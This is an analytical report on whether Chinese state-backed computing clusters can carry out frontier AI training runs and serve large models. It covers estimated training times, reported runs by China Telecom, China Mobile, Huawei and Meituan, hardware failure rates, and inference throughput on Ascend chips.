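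## Can state-backed clusters carry out frontier training runs?

The largest state-backed clusters can finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about two months, but a run of 10^26 would take them roughly a year and a half. City-level computing centers are far too small for either. China Telecom has trained several large models on its own clusters, but the models trailed the best of their time by more than one would expect from the amount of computing used to train them.

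### How long a run would take

Training time is the total number of operations divided by the product of the cluster's peak rate and its MFU. The table uses 30 percent as the standard MFU because Huawei reached that level on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The table also assumes that the cluster never stops and that one job uses all of it.

| Capacity | Peak, EFLOPS | 10^25 operations, 30% MFU | 10^26, 20% MFU | 10^26, 30% MFU | 10^26, 40% MFU |
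|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local center | 0.1 | 11 years | 158 years | 106 years | 79 years |
| Harbin | 6.93 | 56 days | 835 days | 557 days | 418 days |
| 100,000 cards as fast as an A100 | 31 | 12 days | 187 days | 124 days | 93 days |
| National total, if it were one machine | 2,185 | 4 hours | 2.6 days | 1.8 days | 1.3 days |

MFU matters a great deal for mid-sized clusters. Raising it from 20 to 40 percent would save a cluster like Harbin more than a year. But the small center would need 32 years to perform 10^26 operations even at 100 percent MFU.

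A run of 10^25 operations is a much more realistic goal, since a cluster of Harbin's size could do about six a year.

Training in FP8 could shorten these times, because chips that support it do about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8. But the Ascend 910B and 910C don't support it, so most state-backed centers would first need the 950 generation.

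A startup renting from a city would struggle to get a whole cluster to itself for months, but China Telecom and China Mobile have their own clusters and model laboratories.

### What the telecom companies have trained

China Telecom's best-documented run produced TeleChat2-115B, which the company announced in autumn 2024. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the run used 10 trillion tokens and up to 8,000 Ascend chips at the Shanghai center of CTYun, China Telecom's cloud business. That center is very likely the Lingang cluster, in which case the cluster's unnamed domestic chips are 910Bs. The company had trained the previous TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s.

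TeleChat2 is a dense model, so every token uses all 115 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations. That is 7 percent of the 10^26 yardstick and a little over a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. MFU fell only slightly as the cluster grew, from 36.3 percent on 512 chips to 34.1 percent on 6,144. The whole run would have taken about 95 days on 6,144 chips.

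Wang and colleagues also compared their models with others on four tests. MATH500 consists of math problems, IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, BFCL tests how well it uses software tools, and AlignBench scores answers to Chinese-language questions on a 10-point scale. T1, which China Telecom described in July 2025, is a version of the 115-billion-parameter model with further training in reasoning.

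| Model | MATH500 | IFEval | BFCL | AlignBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | 72.0 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 75.0 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 7.49 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 77.7 | 8.06 |
| T1-115B | 94.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 8.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 8.43 |

TeleChat2 came close to GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released its newer o1 models, and o1-mini scored 90 on MATH500. T1, released half a year after DeepSeek-R1, beat o1-mini on MATH500 but trailed R1 on all four benchmarks.

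TeleChat2 scored lower than DeepSeek's V3 despite using twice as much computation, so China Telecom's data and training methods were probably a bigger problem than a shortage of computing. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

China Telecom announced a second model along with TeleChat2. Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips* reports that it had a trillion parameters and that the company named neither the model nor its chips. If the model was dense and trained on 10 trillion tokens like TeleChat2, training would have taken about 21 months on 8,000 chips. China Telecom therefore almost certainly used much less text, or a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using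 Domestic Chips* reports that the announcement referred to tens of thousands of domestic chips, but the later technical paper gives the number as 8,000.

The next trillion-parameter model is better documented. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1,119 billion parameters that ran on 8,192 Ascend devices. The dimensions in the paper imply that each token uses only about 36 billion of those parameters. If training used 15 trillion tokens, a fairly typical amount, it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That would be less than half of TeleChat2's total, even though the model has almost ten times as many parameters. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation its training took.

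TeleChat3 was also some way behind the frontier in quality. It lagged behind GPT-OSS-120B, according to Crypto News Navigator's *China Telecom touts country first AI models based on MoE architecture*, a reposted news article. OpenAI released that model for anyone to download in August 2025, and it was weaker than the company's best models.

China Telecom renamed the series Xing 4 in 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a paper from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pretraining a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. These chips have a combined peak of about 6.4 EFLOPS, nearly the same as Harbin's. But the model is small for such a cluster. Training it would take almost 100 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, so the real total is probably much lower. The paper reports speed rather than the model's abilities, which makes it hard to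 compare Xing 4 with the frontier. In November 2026 the lab was also training trillion-parameter models on Ascend.

Much less is public about Jiutian, China Mobile's model family. Global Times reported that an early version from 2023 had trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The server maker 神州鲲泰 says it supplied Ascend-based racks for Jiutian's routine training. In July 2026 China Mobile said Jiutian 35B ranked second in the world among lightweight models, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take at most 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 18 days on a cluster like the one in Harbin.

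Reports of a larger Jiutian model, with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, are harder to confirm. If the model is dense, training it took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which would make this the largest known run on a state-backed cluster. The Harbin cluster could complete that run in about 100 days at an MFU of 30 percent. If the model is a mixture-of-experts with a tenth of its parameters active, training took a tenth as many operations.

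By the end of 2028, China Mobile plans to explore clusters of 100,000 cards and to bring Jiutian into the world's top tier, according to China Daily.

### How Huawei reached 30 percent

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team, gives the most detailed account of a large training run on Ascend chips. The model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Huawei trained it on its own cluster of about 6,000 chips. At 400 TFLOPS per chip, that cluster peaks at 2.4 EFLOPS, six times as much as the local center in Wuhan.

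Huawei first designed the model to suit the chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 possible designs instead of training them, using a simulator that estimated the time per training step to within about 10 percent. They chose matrix sizes in multiples of 256 because an Ascend chip's matrix-multiplication unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. A matrix that doesn't divide evenly into these blocks would leave part of the unit idle.

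On an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips, MFU was only 18.9 percent. The paper gives the cumulative gain after each of four improvements, so the MFU at each stage can be calculated.

| After adding | Gain over baseline | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Better use of the servers' ordinary processors | 49.2% | 28.2% |
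| Fused operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

Selective recomputation saves memory during training. Training software reuses intermediate results when it works backward through the model to compute gradients. If these results don't fit in memory, the chips can recompute whole layers, but this is slow. Huawei recomputed only the steps that require little computation but produce results that take up a lot of memory. It moved some other results to the server's main memory until the chips needed them.

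Communication was the next problem, because each token has to reach experts on different chips. Huawei first sent data between servers, then distributed it within each server over the faster links. It also overlapped communication with calculation, which hid 95 percent of the communication time. Giving each pipeline group two separate blocks of layers instead of one cut idle time from 19 to 10.5 percent.

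The biggest gain came from reducing delays in the CPUs that send work to the accelerators. When one CPU was late, its accelerator sat idle and thousands of others had to wait for it. Huawei tied tasks to particular CPU cores and removed steps that forced the machines to wait for each other. Finally, it merged several small operations into one, so the chips spent less time moving data in and out of memory.

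The 30 percent may be too favorable, however. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second, or 14 percent of 2.4 EFLOPS. Huawei's MFU probably includes work that the six-operation rule leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, and its chips may have been a slower version of the 910B. An estimate that uses this rule and an MFU of 30 percent could therefore be too optimistic by a factor of up to two. At the speed Huawei measured, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days.

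Pangu Ultra MoE performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 in Huawei's tests. It scored 81.3 to R1's 79.8 on the AIME 2024 math competition, and 64.3 to R1's 65.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Huawei published these results in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after OpenAI released the stronger o3.

### DeepSeek's failure and what has changed

The strongest evidence against training on Huawei's Ascend chips comes from DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful run and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

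TeleChat2 had finished its pretraining on Ascend chips a year earlier, so a large run on them was possible. But China Telecom worked under much easier conditions than DeepSeek, which had years of software tuned for Nvidia and a competitive model to deliver soon. China Telecom used Huawei's training framework, MindSpore, and the TeleChat3 paper lists more than a dozen Huawei employees as authors. The company also designed its models to suit the chips. For Xing 4, it chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10 percent.

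The clearest progress since then comes from a private company, the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, so the run took about 10^25 operations. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says the accelerators were in supernodes and that the company never had to return to an earlier version because training had gone wrong. The run used 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan claims the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on some tests of coding and agents.

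This is good evidence that Chinese hardware can handle a run of 10^25 operations. If Meituan's chips are as fast as a 910B, its cluster has about three times Harbin's peak performance. China Mobile's November tender is for 52,160 supernode chips, about as many as Meituan's cluster has, so a similar state-backed cluster is possible if China Mobile keeps the chips in one cluster.

DeepSeek was still more cautious in 2026. Its V4-pro model, released in April, used Chinese chips only for inference, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*.

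The table compares the runs. The estimates marked "per 10 trillion tokens" are for models without a reliable token count.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Estimated operations | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | China Telecom | 115 | 10 | 6.9 × 10^24 | up to 8,000 Ascend |
| TeleChat3, largest | China Telecom | about 36 | – | 2.2 × 10^24 per 10 trillion tokens | 8,192 Ascend |
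| Xing 4, 285 billion | China Telecom | 17 | – | 1.0 × 10^24 per 10 trillion tokens | 8,192 Ascend 910C |
| Jiutian, 200 billion (unconfirmed) | China Mobile | up to 200 | 15 | at most 1.8 × 10^25 | – |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 39 | – | 2.3 × 10^24 per 10 trillion tokens | about 6,000 Ascend |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | about 48 | over 35 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 50,000 domestic |

Apart from the uncertain Jiutian run, no state-backed run in the table appears to have reached even 10^25 operations, and the newer models use less computation per token than TeleChat2 did. China Telecom seems to have chosen designs that need little computation to train and run, even though its newest cluster could complete a training run several times larger.

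### Faults and restarts

Wang and colleagues list 184 hardware failures during TeleChat2's pretraining. The optical modules that connect servers to the network caused 36, and the accelerators' high-speed memory caused 33. Engineers often struggled to find the machine where a fault had started, because error codes were hard to interpret and one failure could set off others.

The cluster became more reliable as training went on. China Telecom inspected the weakest parts more often, replaced them sooner and sped up saving and loading the model. The average time between failures rose to four days, and the cluster was up for more than 99 percent of each week. The longest stretch without an interruption was 12 days. A 557-day run on a cluster like Harbin would need 47 such stretches in a row.

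The average of one failure every four days most likely covers only the later part of the TeleChat2 run, only the core hardware, or both. At that rate, 184 failures would take two years, but the run probably lasted a few months. The rate also seems very low next to Meta's Llama 3 training on about 16,000 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours.

How much training time faults waste depends on how long recovery takes. If lost work and restarting take up half an hour per fault, one fault every three hours wastes about 17 percent of a run, while one every four days wastes about half a percent. CAICT describes a cluster of 18,432 domestic accelerators where better storage software halved the time needed to restore a saved model. This is almost certainly the Harbin cluster, because 18,432 chips at 376 TFLOPS each, the usual figure for the Ascend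 910B2, would match Harbin's 6.93 EFLOPS.

At the same failure rate per chip, China Telecom's four days would shrink to less than eight hours with 100,000 chips. Meituan's earlier LongCat-Flash run is encouraging. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model trained on 20 trillion tokens in 30 days using tens of thousands of accelerators, and training was running 98.48 percent of the time, without engineers having to fix faults by hand.

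Some faults slow a training run without stopping it. Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when they have little to do. Training TeleChat3 involved many very short operations, so the chips kept slowing down mid-run. Liu and colleagues report that a firmware change made training on 4,096 chips 25 to 30 percent faster. Programs that monitored the cluster's health also slowed training, and fixing that gained another 3 to 5 percent.

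Numerical errors are harder to notice. Before launching a large run, the China Telecom team trained a small version of the model on two kinds of hardware and compared the results. The first predictions matched, but the models soon diverged because the two software frameworks applied weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters, in different ways. Without this test, the team might have discovered the error only after weeks of training on thousands of chips.

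The published evidence on the reliability of Ascend clusters comes almost entirely from companies that finished their training runs. Companies rarely publish technical papers about failed runs like DeepSeek's, so the evidence probably makes the clusters look more reliable than they are.

### Do better algorithms make mid-sized clusters enough?

If each generation of algorithms needs less computing to reach the same ability, a cluster that is too small today could be large enough in a few years. The best example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Those chips have a combined peak of about 2 EFLOPS, less than a third of Harbin's. The run took roughly an eighth of GPT-4's estimated operations and produced a better model, which DeepSeek then trained further to make R1.

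The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 a little over two years from now. A cluster like Harbin could perform 10^25 operations in 56 days.

State-backed teams can use many of these advances for free. Xing 4 combines two methods from DeepSeek that reduce the computing resources needed to process long documents with a third from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulations by China Telecom, the combination processed long prompts 4.68 times as fast as the first DeepSeek method alone.

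Better software can also make up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen et al., 2026), AI agents wrote a new training program for each combination of model and chip. The agents first had to reproduce an established program's results exactly, and could then optimize for speed. On Nvidia H100s and Ascend 910s, the new programs raised MFU by 4.7 to 33.2 percent relative to the originals. The largest gain would raise an MFU of 30 percent to 40 percent and shorten Harbin's 10^26 run from 557 days to 418. But the longest tests used models with at most a billion parameters, so the gains may be smaller on thousands of chips.

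However, better algorithms help large clusters too. By the time a cluster like Harbin can match today's 10^26 run, the leading companies will be using the same methods with far more computing. Some of their best methods may also stay secret for years. Algorithmic progress therefore makes it easier for a mid-sized cluster to match an older frontier model, but not necessarily to train a new one.

Discovering better algorithms also takes computing. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 excludes its earlier research and test runs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. A laboratory with one Harbin-sized cluster has to choose between using it for a two-month run and for experiments.

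The Chinese papers describe several ways to avoid full-scale experiments. Huawei simulated most of its model designs because training them would have cost too much. China Telecom tested different mixtures of training data on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters because doing so with 115 billion was too expensive. Its engineers used to take about a week to choose how to divide a model among thousands of chips, working in sessions of around four hours on the large cluster. They later wrote software that did most of this by calculation in half a day.

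The need to run experiments is less of a problem for China's scattered centers than for a single mid-sized cluster, because most experiments are small. Huawei compared design choices on a test model with 20 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of them active. Training it on a trillion tokens would take about 10^22 operations, which a 100-PFLOPS center could do in four days at an MFU of 30 percent. Wuxi's 20 centers could run 20 or more such tests at once.

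Reinforcement learning may be similar. Xing 4's training system uses one group of accelerators to attempt tasks and another to update the model. The two groups mainly exchange finished attempts and new parameters. The model has 285 billion parameters, which take up 570 gigabytes in FP16, so sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take less than eight minutes. A developer could therefore put the accelerators that attempt tasks in other cities if it updated their parameters only every few hours.

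The harder problem is getting a leading laboratory to use these centers. Its researchers would need the same software at every site, and they would have to put unpublished methods and models on machines owned by city governments or by rivals like China Telecom. For a company that can afford its own chips, that is probably a bigger drawback than the size of the centers.

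## What inference and smaller-scale work suits these centers?

Even a small local center has enough memory to run the largest open AI models, and it can easily fine-tune smaller ones. In Huawei's own tests, its newer Ascend chips ran DeepSeek-R1 about 90 percent as fast as Nvidia's H100, though a small university team had much more trouble with Ascend. Fine-tuning and local office work probably can't keep most centers busy. Their spare capacity could help frontier laboratories produce training data or serve users, but there is very little public evidence that laboratories use it this way.

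### What fits in 100 PFLOPS

CAICT said in November 2025 that pretraining a large model needs a ten-thousand-card cluster, but that a center of about 100 PFLOPS is enough to run trained models, or to train and fine-tune models of around ten billion parameters or fewer.

Most centers seem to be at least that large. The China Academy of Industrial Internet (2026), a government research institute, puts 20 percent of centers above 1,000 PFLOPS, 70 percent between 300 and 1,000, and 10 percent below 100. These shares total 100 percent but omit centers between 100 and 300 PFLOPS, such as Guizhou's hub center, so they are only a rough guide.

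Open models have become much larger since CAICT's study. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. It ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A center that can run Kimi K3 can offer customers a model fairly close to the frontier. In November, Moonshot released an even larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

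A model's parameters have to fit in the accelerators' memory. The table assumes 8 bits per parameter and Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each. At 400 TFLOPS per chip, a 100-PFLOPS center has 250 chips, enough to fill 31 servers. The parameter counts for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and those for the V4 models come from DeepSeek.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Used per token, billions | 910Bs needed for the parameters | Eight-card servers | Copies in the center |
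|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 44 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 25 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| A ten-billion-parameter model | 10 | 10 | 1 | – | about 250 |

CAICT's threshold therefore holds up even for models much larger than those in its study. Slower chips would make the threshold even easier to meet. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026), a paper on inference software, gives the 910B's peak as 256 TFLOPS, perhaps for a slower version of the chip. At that speed, a 100-PFLOPS center would have about 390 chips and over 50% more memory.

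Six servers are a bare minimum for Kimi K3 because they leave little memory for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends a supernode of at least 64 accelerators, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute, partly because each token goes to 16 of 896 experts and the chips have to exchange a lot of data. With 64 chips per copy, the center could run three copies, but the ordinary links between its servers would slow them down.

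Moonshot releases the model mostly in a 4-bit format, and according to AMD it takes up about 1.56 terabytes. That would fit on 25 of the 910Bs. But the chip's fast matrix units work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so its slower vector units would first have to convert the parameters.

### How memory speed limits the answers

The chips must read the model's parameters from memory for every token, and a 910B reads about 1.6 terabytes per second. A ten-billion-parameter model takes up 10 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so one chip can generate at most about 160 tokens per second for a single user.

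Serving many users together is far more efficient, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less when the number of users is small, since different users' tokens need different experts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports that one with 375 billion parameters takes up 706 GiB (about 758 gigabytes) in a 16-bit format, but the chips read only 47 GiB to generate one token.

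Two servers with eight 910Bs each could hold this model and read about 26 terabytes per second from memory in total, enough to generate at most about 500 tokens per second for one user. Serving 100 users at once would raise total output only about sevenfold, to about 3,400 tokens per second, or around 34 per user. Each token uses 8 of 192 experts per layer, so if the choices were random, 100 users would need nearly 99 percent of the experts at every step. The chips would then have to read almost the whole model each time, which takes about 30 milliseconds.

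Adding users would increase the total further, because the chips are already reading nearly everything. The limit is then usually the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier text in each conversation. Long documents and agents' work histories fill it quickly. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on an inference system for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, sets a limit of about 8,000 tokens per device for this reason. Groups of four devices can handle up to 32,000 tokens, and the system sends longer requests to separate machines.

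### How well Ascend chips serve large models

Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 Ascend 910C chips in a CloudMatrix supernode, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* compares the results with published figures for Nvidia chips.

| System | Prompt tokens read per second, per chip | Answer tokens written per second, per chip |
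|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's own service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed at both tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the number of simultaneous users and the delay between tokens differed. The Nvidia chips are also older models. But the results are good for a chip with less memory bandwidth than the H100, and the supernode partly makes up for the lower bandwidth by combining many chips. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, a Huawei presentation (Tan, 2025), puts the supernode's total memory bandwidth at more than twice that of an Nvidia NVL72 rack.

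Huawei converted R1 to 8-bit integers for the test, which barely affected its answers. On the AIME 2024 math competition, for example, the converted model scored 79.0 percent and DeepSeek's own service scored 78.1.

A center can get over three times as much output from its chips if its customers accept slower answers. When Huawei allowed up to 50 milliseconds between tokens, each chip served 96 users at once and produced 1,943 tokens per second in total. When Huawei cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip could serve only eight users, and its total output fell to 538 tokens per second.

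*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a later system that the company uses for paying customers. It reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip under favorable conditions, with every prompt and every answer about 2,000 tokens long and all requests starting to generate output at the same time. In the paper's more realistic production example, sixteen servers handled prompts averaging 13,000 tokens and answers averaging 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then received about 29 per second. The paper doesn't give the output per chip for this case.

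In this system, older 910Bs can process prompts, but only 910Cs generate answers, because generation needs the supernode's fast links. City centers that struggle to rent out their 910Bs could use them this way, but only if the chips are near a supernode, since they must quickly send each prompt's KV cache to the 910Cs.

Spreading one model across many chips also makes inference more vulnerable to faults. In Huawei's first version, one broken chip forced an entire small cluster to restart. Huawei later made it possible to restart only part of the cluster or run the model on fewer chips. After a brief network fault, the system now goes back one step and repeats the calculation. If part of a chip's memory fails, the software stops using that part and loses only some requests.

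The best evidence from a state-backed center is the 2.5- to 4.3-fold speedup that China Telecom's engineers achieved at Shaoguan by tuning the same model. CAICT doesn't report tokens per second, so it's impossible to tell whether the center matched Huawei's own results. In a city without such engineers, the model might run at close to its untuned speed.

### What went wrong for a small team

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes problems such a user can encounter. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, ran two models on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. One was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded other AI models' answers to questions about values and safety. The other, intended for medical use, was a version of the same model that could also interpret images.

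According to TrendForce, Chinese chipmakers had advertised support for DeepSeek-V4 from the day of its release in April, with Huawei advertising support for both V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Yu still had to make 12 changes to the inference software's source code before both models worked properly. Many of the faults came from unusual combinations, such as using images with a model split into two pipeline stages. One fault silently corrupted the model's output without causing a crash.

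The text model had other problems. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported memory-address errors and stopped the program. Yu wrote a monitoring program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure, and each start took several minutes. Total output was highest with about four streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream ran about five times slower. Each stream evidently carried many requests, so the machine could probably serve more than four people at once.

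Both models eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 percent on MMMU, a test with pictures and diagrams, which was at least as good as the reference version. Yu concludes that most of the cost of using these chips is engineering work rather than hardware, but doesn't give figures for either.

The study covers one machine, one software version and two models chosen for their difficulty, so a center that runs simpler models should have fewer problems. Huawei got much better results on similar chips, probably because its engineers wrote their own serving software and tuned it for the hardware. This suggests that a local center should offer a few models that its supplier has already tested, and leave unusual models to customers with their own engineers.

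### What local centers run

Most of CAICT's examples are of this simpler kind. The Nanjing center helps customers fine-tune and shrink models and install them on the customers' own equipment. Hangzhou's offers small versions of DeepSeek for finance, medicine, education and manufacturing, which companies can train further on their own data instead of building a model from scratch. Wuhan's customers work on factories, farming, self-driving cars and city government, and its researchers specialize partly in satellite images.

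The Yunnan center belongs to a provincial transport company that had collected traffic data for nearly 20 years. The company runs Huawei's Pangu models and DeepSeek there and keeps a 600-gigabyte collection of industry text. The company has 36 AI applications for building, operating and maintaining roads and related services. The center also has more than 45,000 CPU cores, so some of the business and government systems it supports may not use accelerators.

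| Center | Users | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | about 100 or more institutes, universities and companies | more than 150 models adapted |
| Hangzhou | more than 500 schools and companies | more than 30 industry models, 200 applications |
| Wuhan | more than 400 companies | more than 300 applications |
| Yunnan transport company | its own staff and transport systems | 36 applications |
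| Dalian | 174 research teams and 55 companies | 5 industry models, more than 150 applications |

These numbers show that the centers have found customers, but they don't measure how busy the accelerators are. Dalian's 229 accounts could include a team that trained one small model in 2023 and hasn't used the center since. In CAICT's study, only Ningbo and Lichuan report anything like a load figure, and both figures have the problems described earlier.

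Fine-tuning is also too small a job to fill a center. Training a ten-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. A 100-PFLOPS center with an MFU of 30 percent could do that in 33 minutes and produce 30 industry models like Hangzhou's in 17 hours. Even if each model took 100 attempts, the work would take only about ten weeks.

Running the finished models takes more computing, but a city government may not need enough of it to fill the center either. If each 910B in the center generated tokens a quarter as fast as the 910Cs in Huawei's first test, all 250 together could generate about 10 billion tokens a day. If 20,000 city employees each received 10,000 tokens of answers a day, they would use 2 percent of that. Use would rise during office hours, and agents could multiply the total, but the center would probably still need outside customers.

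Those customers could be small manufacturers. The China Academy of Industrial Internet expects many of them to fine-tune existing models for tasks such as finding defects, planning production and saving energy. But most of its examples of successful industrial AI involve large companies such as Geely and Audi, and some of these companies have their own computing centers.

### When distance from users matters

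For most chatbots and agents, a center can be thousands of kilometers away. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, so a signal from Shanghai to Karamay and back takes at least 30 milliseconds. In Huawei's production example, users waited 900 milliseconds for the first token. The distance would add about 3 percent to that wait but wouldn't slow the rest of the answer, because the tokens arrive one after another.

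For text, western centers are generally close enough for inference, provided that the connection is reliable. CAICT's limit of 50 milliseconds for text chat seems to suggest otherwise, but CAICT doesn't say what the limit covers. If it covered the time to the first token, no service with a 0.9-second wait could meet it. The limit makes more sense as the time between tokens, which depends on the chips and hardly at all on distance.

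Talking robots are harder to serve, because CAICT allows them 100 milliseconds and the round trip to Karamay would take nearly a third of that. Factory control is harder still. The China Academy of Industrial Internet limits real-time control to 5 milliseconds, and precise robotic assembly needs network delays measured in microseconds. In 5 milliseconds, light can travel through at most 500 kilometers of fiber and back, with no time left for calculation. Factories often put small computers next to the machines, so even a center in the same city may be of little use for the fastest tasks.

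Work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as fine-tuning or processing scanned documents overnight, can run anywhere. For this work and for chat, a nearby center's main advantage may be that customers trust it with their data. The Wenzhou center, owned by the city's data company, offers a DeepSeek service with encrypted storage and controlled access. Hospitals and government offices may prefer it to a cheaper center in another province, even if it responds no faster.

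### Could inference help build frontier models?

Inference is also part of building a frontier model. Reinforcement learning needs it to generate the model's attempts at tasks, and laboratories use models to write synthetic data, such as worked math solutions, for training other models. Teams of agents can write code and run experiments for researchers. Not all of these uses need one giant cluster.

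Generating synthetic data may suit scattered centers best. In Huawei's first test, the 160 chips that generated answers had a combined peak of about 125 PFLOPS and produced 311,000 tokens per second. At that rate, they could generate a trillion tokens, about 7 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set, in 37 days. A local center with 910Bs in ordinary servers would be slower, but even at a quarter of the speed it would need only five months. Only some of the text would be good enough to use, and checking it takes more computing.

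A laboratory wouldn't have to reveal an unpublished model either, since the center could use an open one such as Kimi K3. The laboratory would only have to share its prompts and the results. Grading is similar. Yu's text model scored 20 AI models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts each, and an interruption did little harm because nobody was waiting for a reply.

Reinforcement learning is harder to move to these centers because they need regular updates of the unpublished model. Sending each update of a model as large as Kimi K3, at 8 bits per parameter, would take about 37 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Attempts at tasks by an outdated model may be less useful for training.

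State-backed centers could also help by serving ordinary users, which would free a laboratory's better chips for training. By Huawei's figures, about 32,000 Ascend 910Cs could take over the serving work of 29,000 H100s, and those H100s could then complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. China Mobile's two largest orders of 2026 include more than twice as many supernode chips as the 910Cs needed. About 250 small local centers would match the 910Cs' peak performance, but their slower links would make them a poor substitute.

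The benefit depends on which chips the laboratory frees. Nvidia's H20s, which many Chinese companies use for inference, would be little help in a large training run. H100-class chips would help more, but only if they were in one cluster.

DeepSeek's use of Chinese chips to run V4-Pro is the closest public example of this division of labor. The company also tested its method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and it made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on both, according to zerofuturetech's *DeepSeek V4*. This shows that a leading laboratory takes Ascend seriously for inference, but not that any of the chips belong to a state-backed center. Huawei Cloud also serves DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, but it belongs to a private company.

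Centers in Chongqing and Lichuan run DeepSeek's open models for their own customers. This may slightly reduce the requests sent to DeepSeek's servers, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek rents capacity there. China Telecom uses state-owned clusters for its own models, including further training in reasoning, but these have trailed the frontier.

None of CAICT's case studies mentions an outside laboratory that used a local center for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because CAICT wrote its study to show how centers help local industries, and a laboratory that rented a few hundred cards through a platform like Shanghai's would have no reason to announce it.
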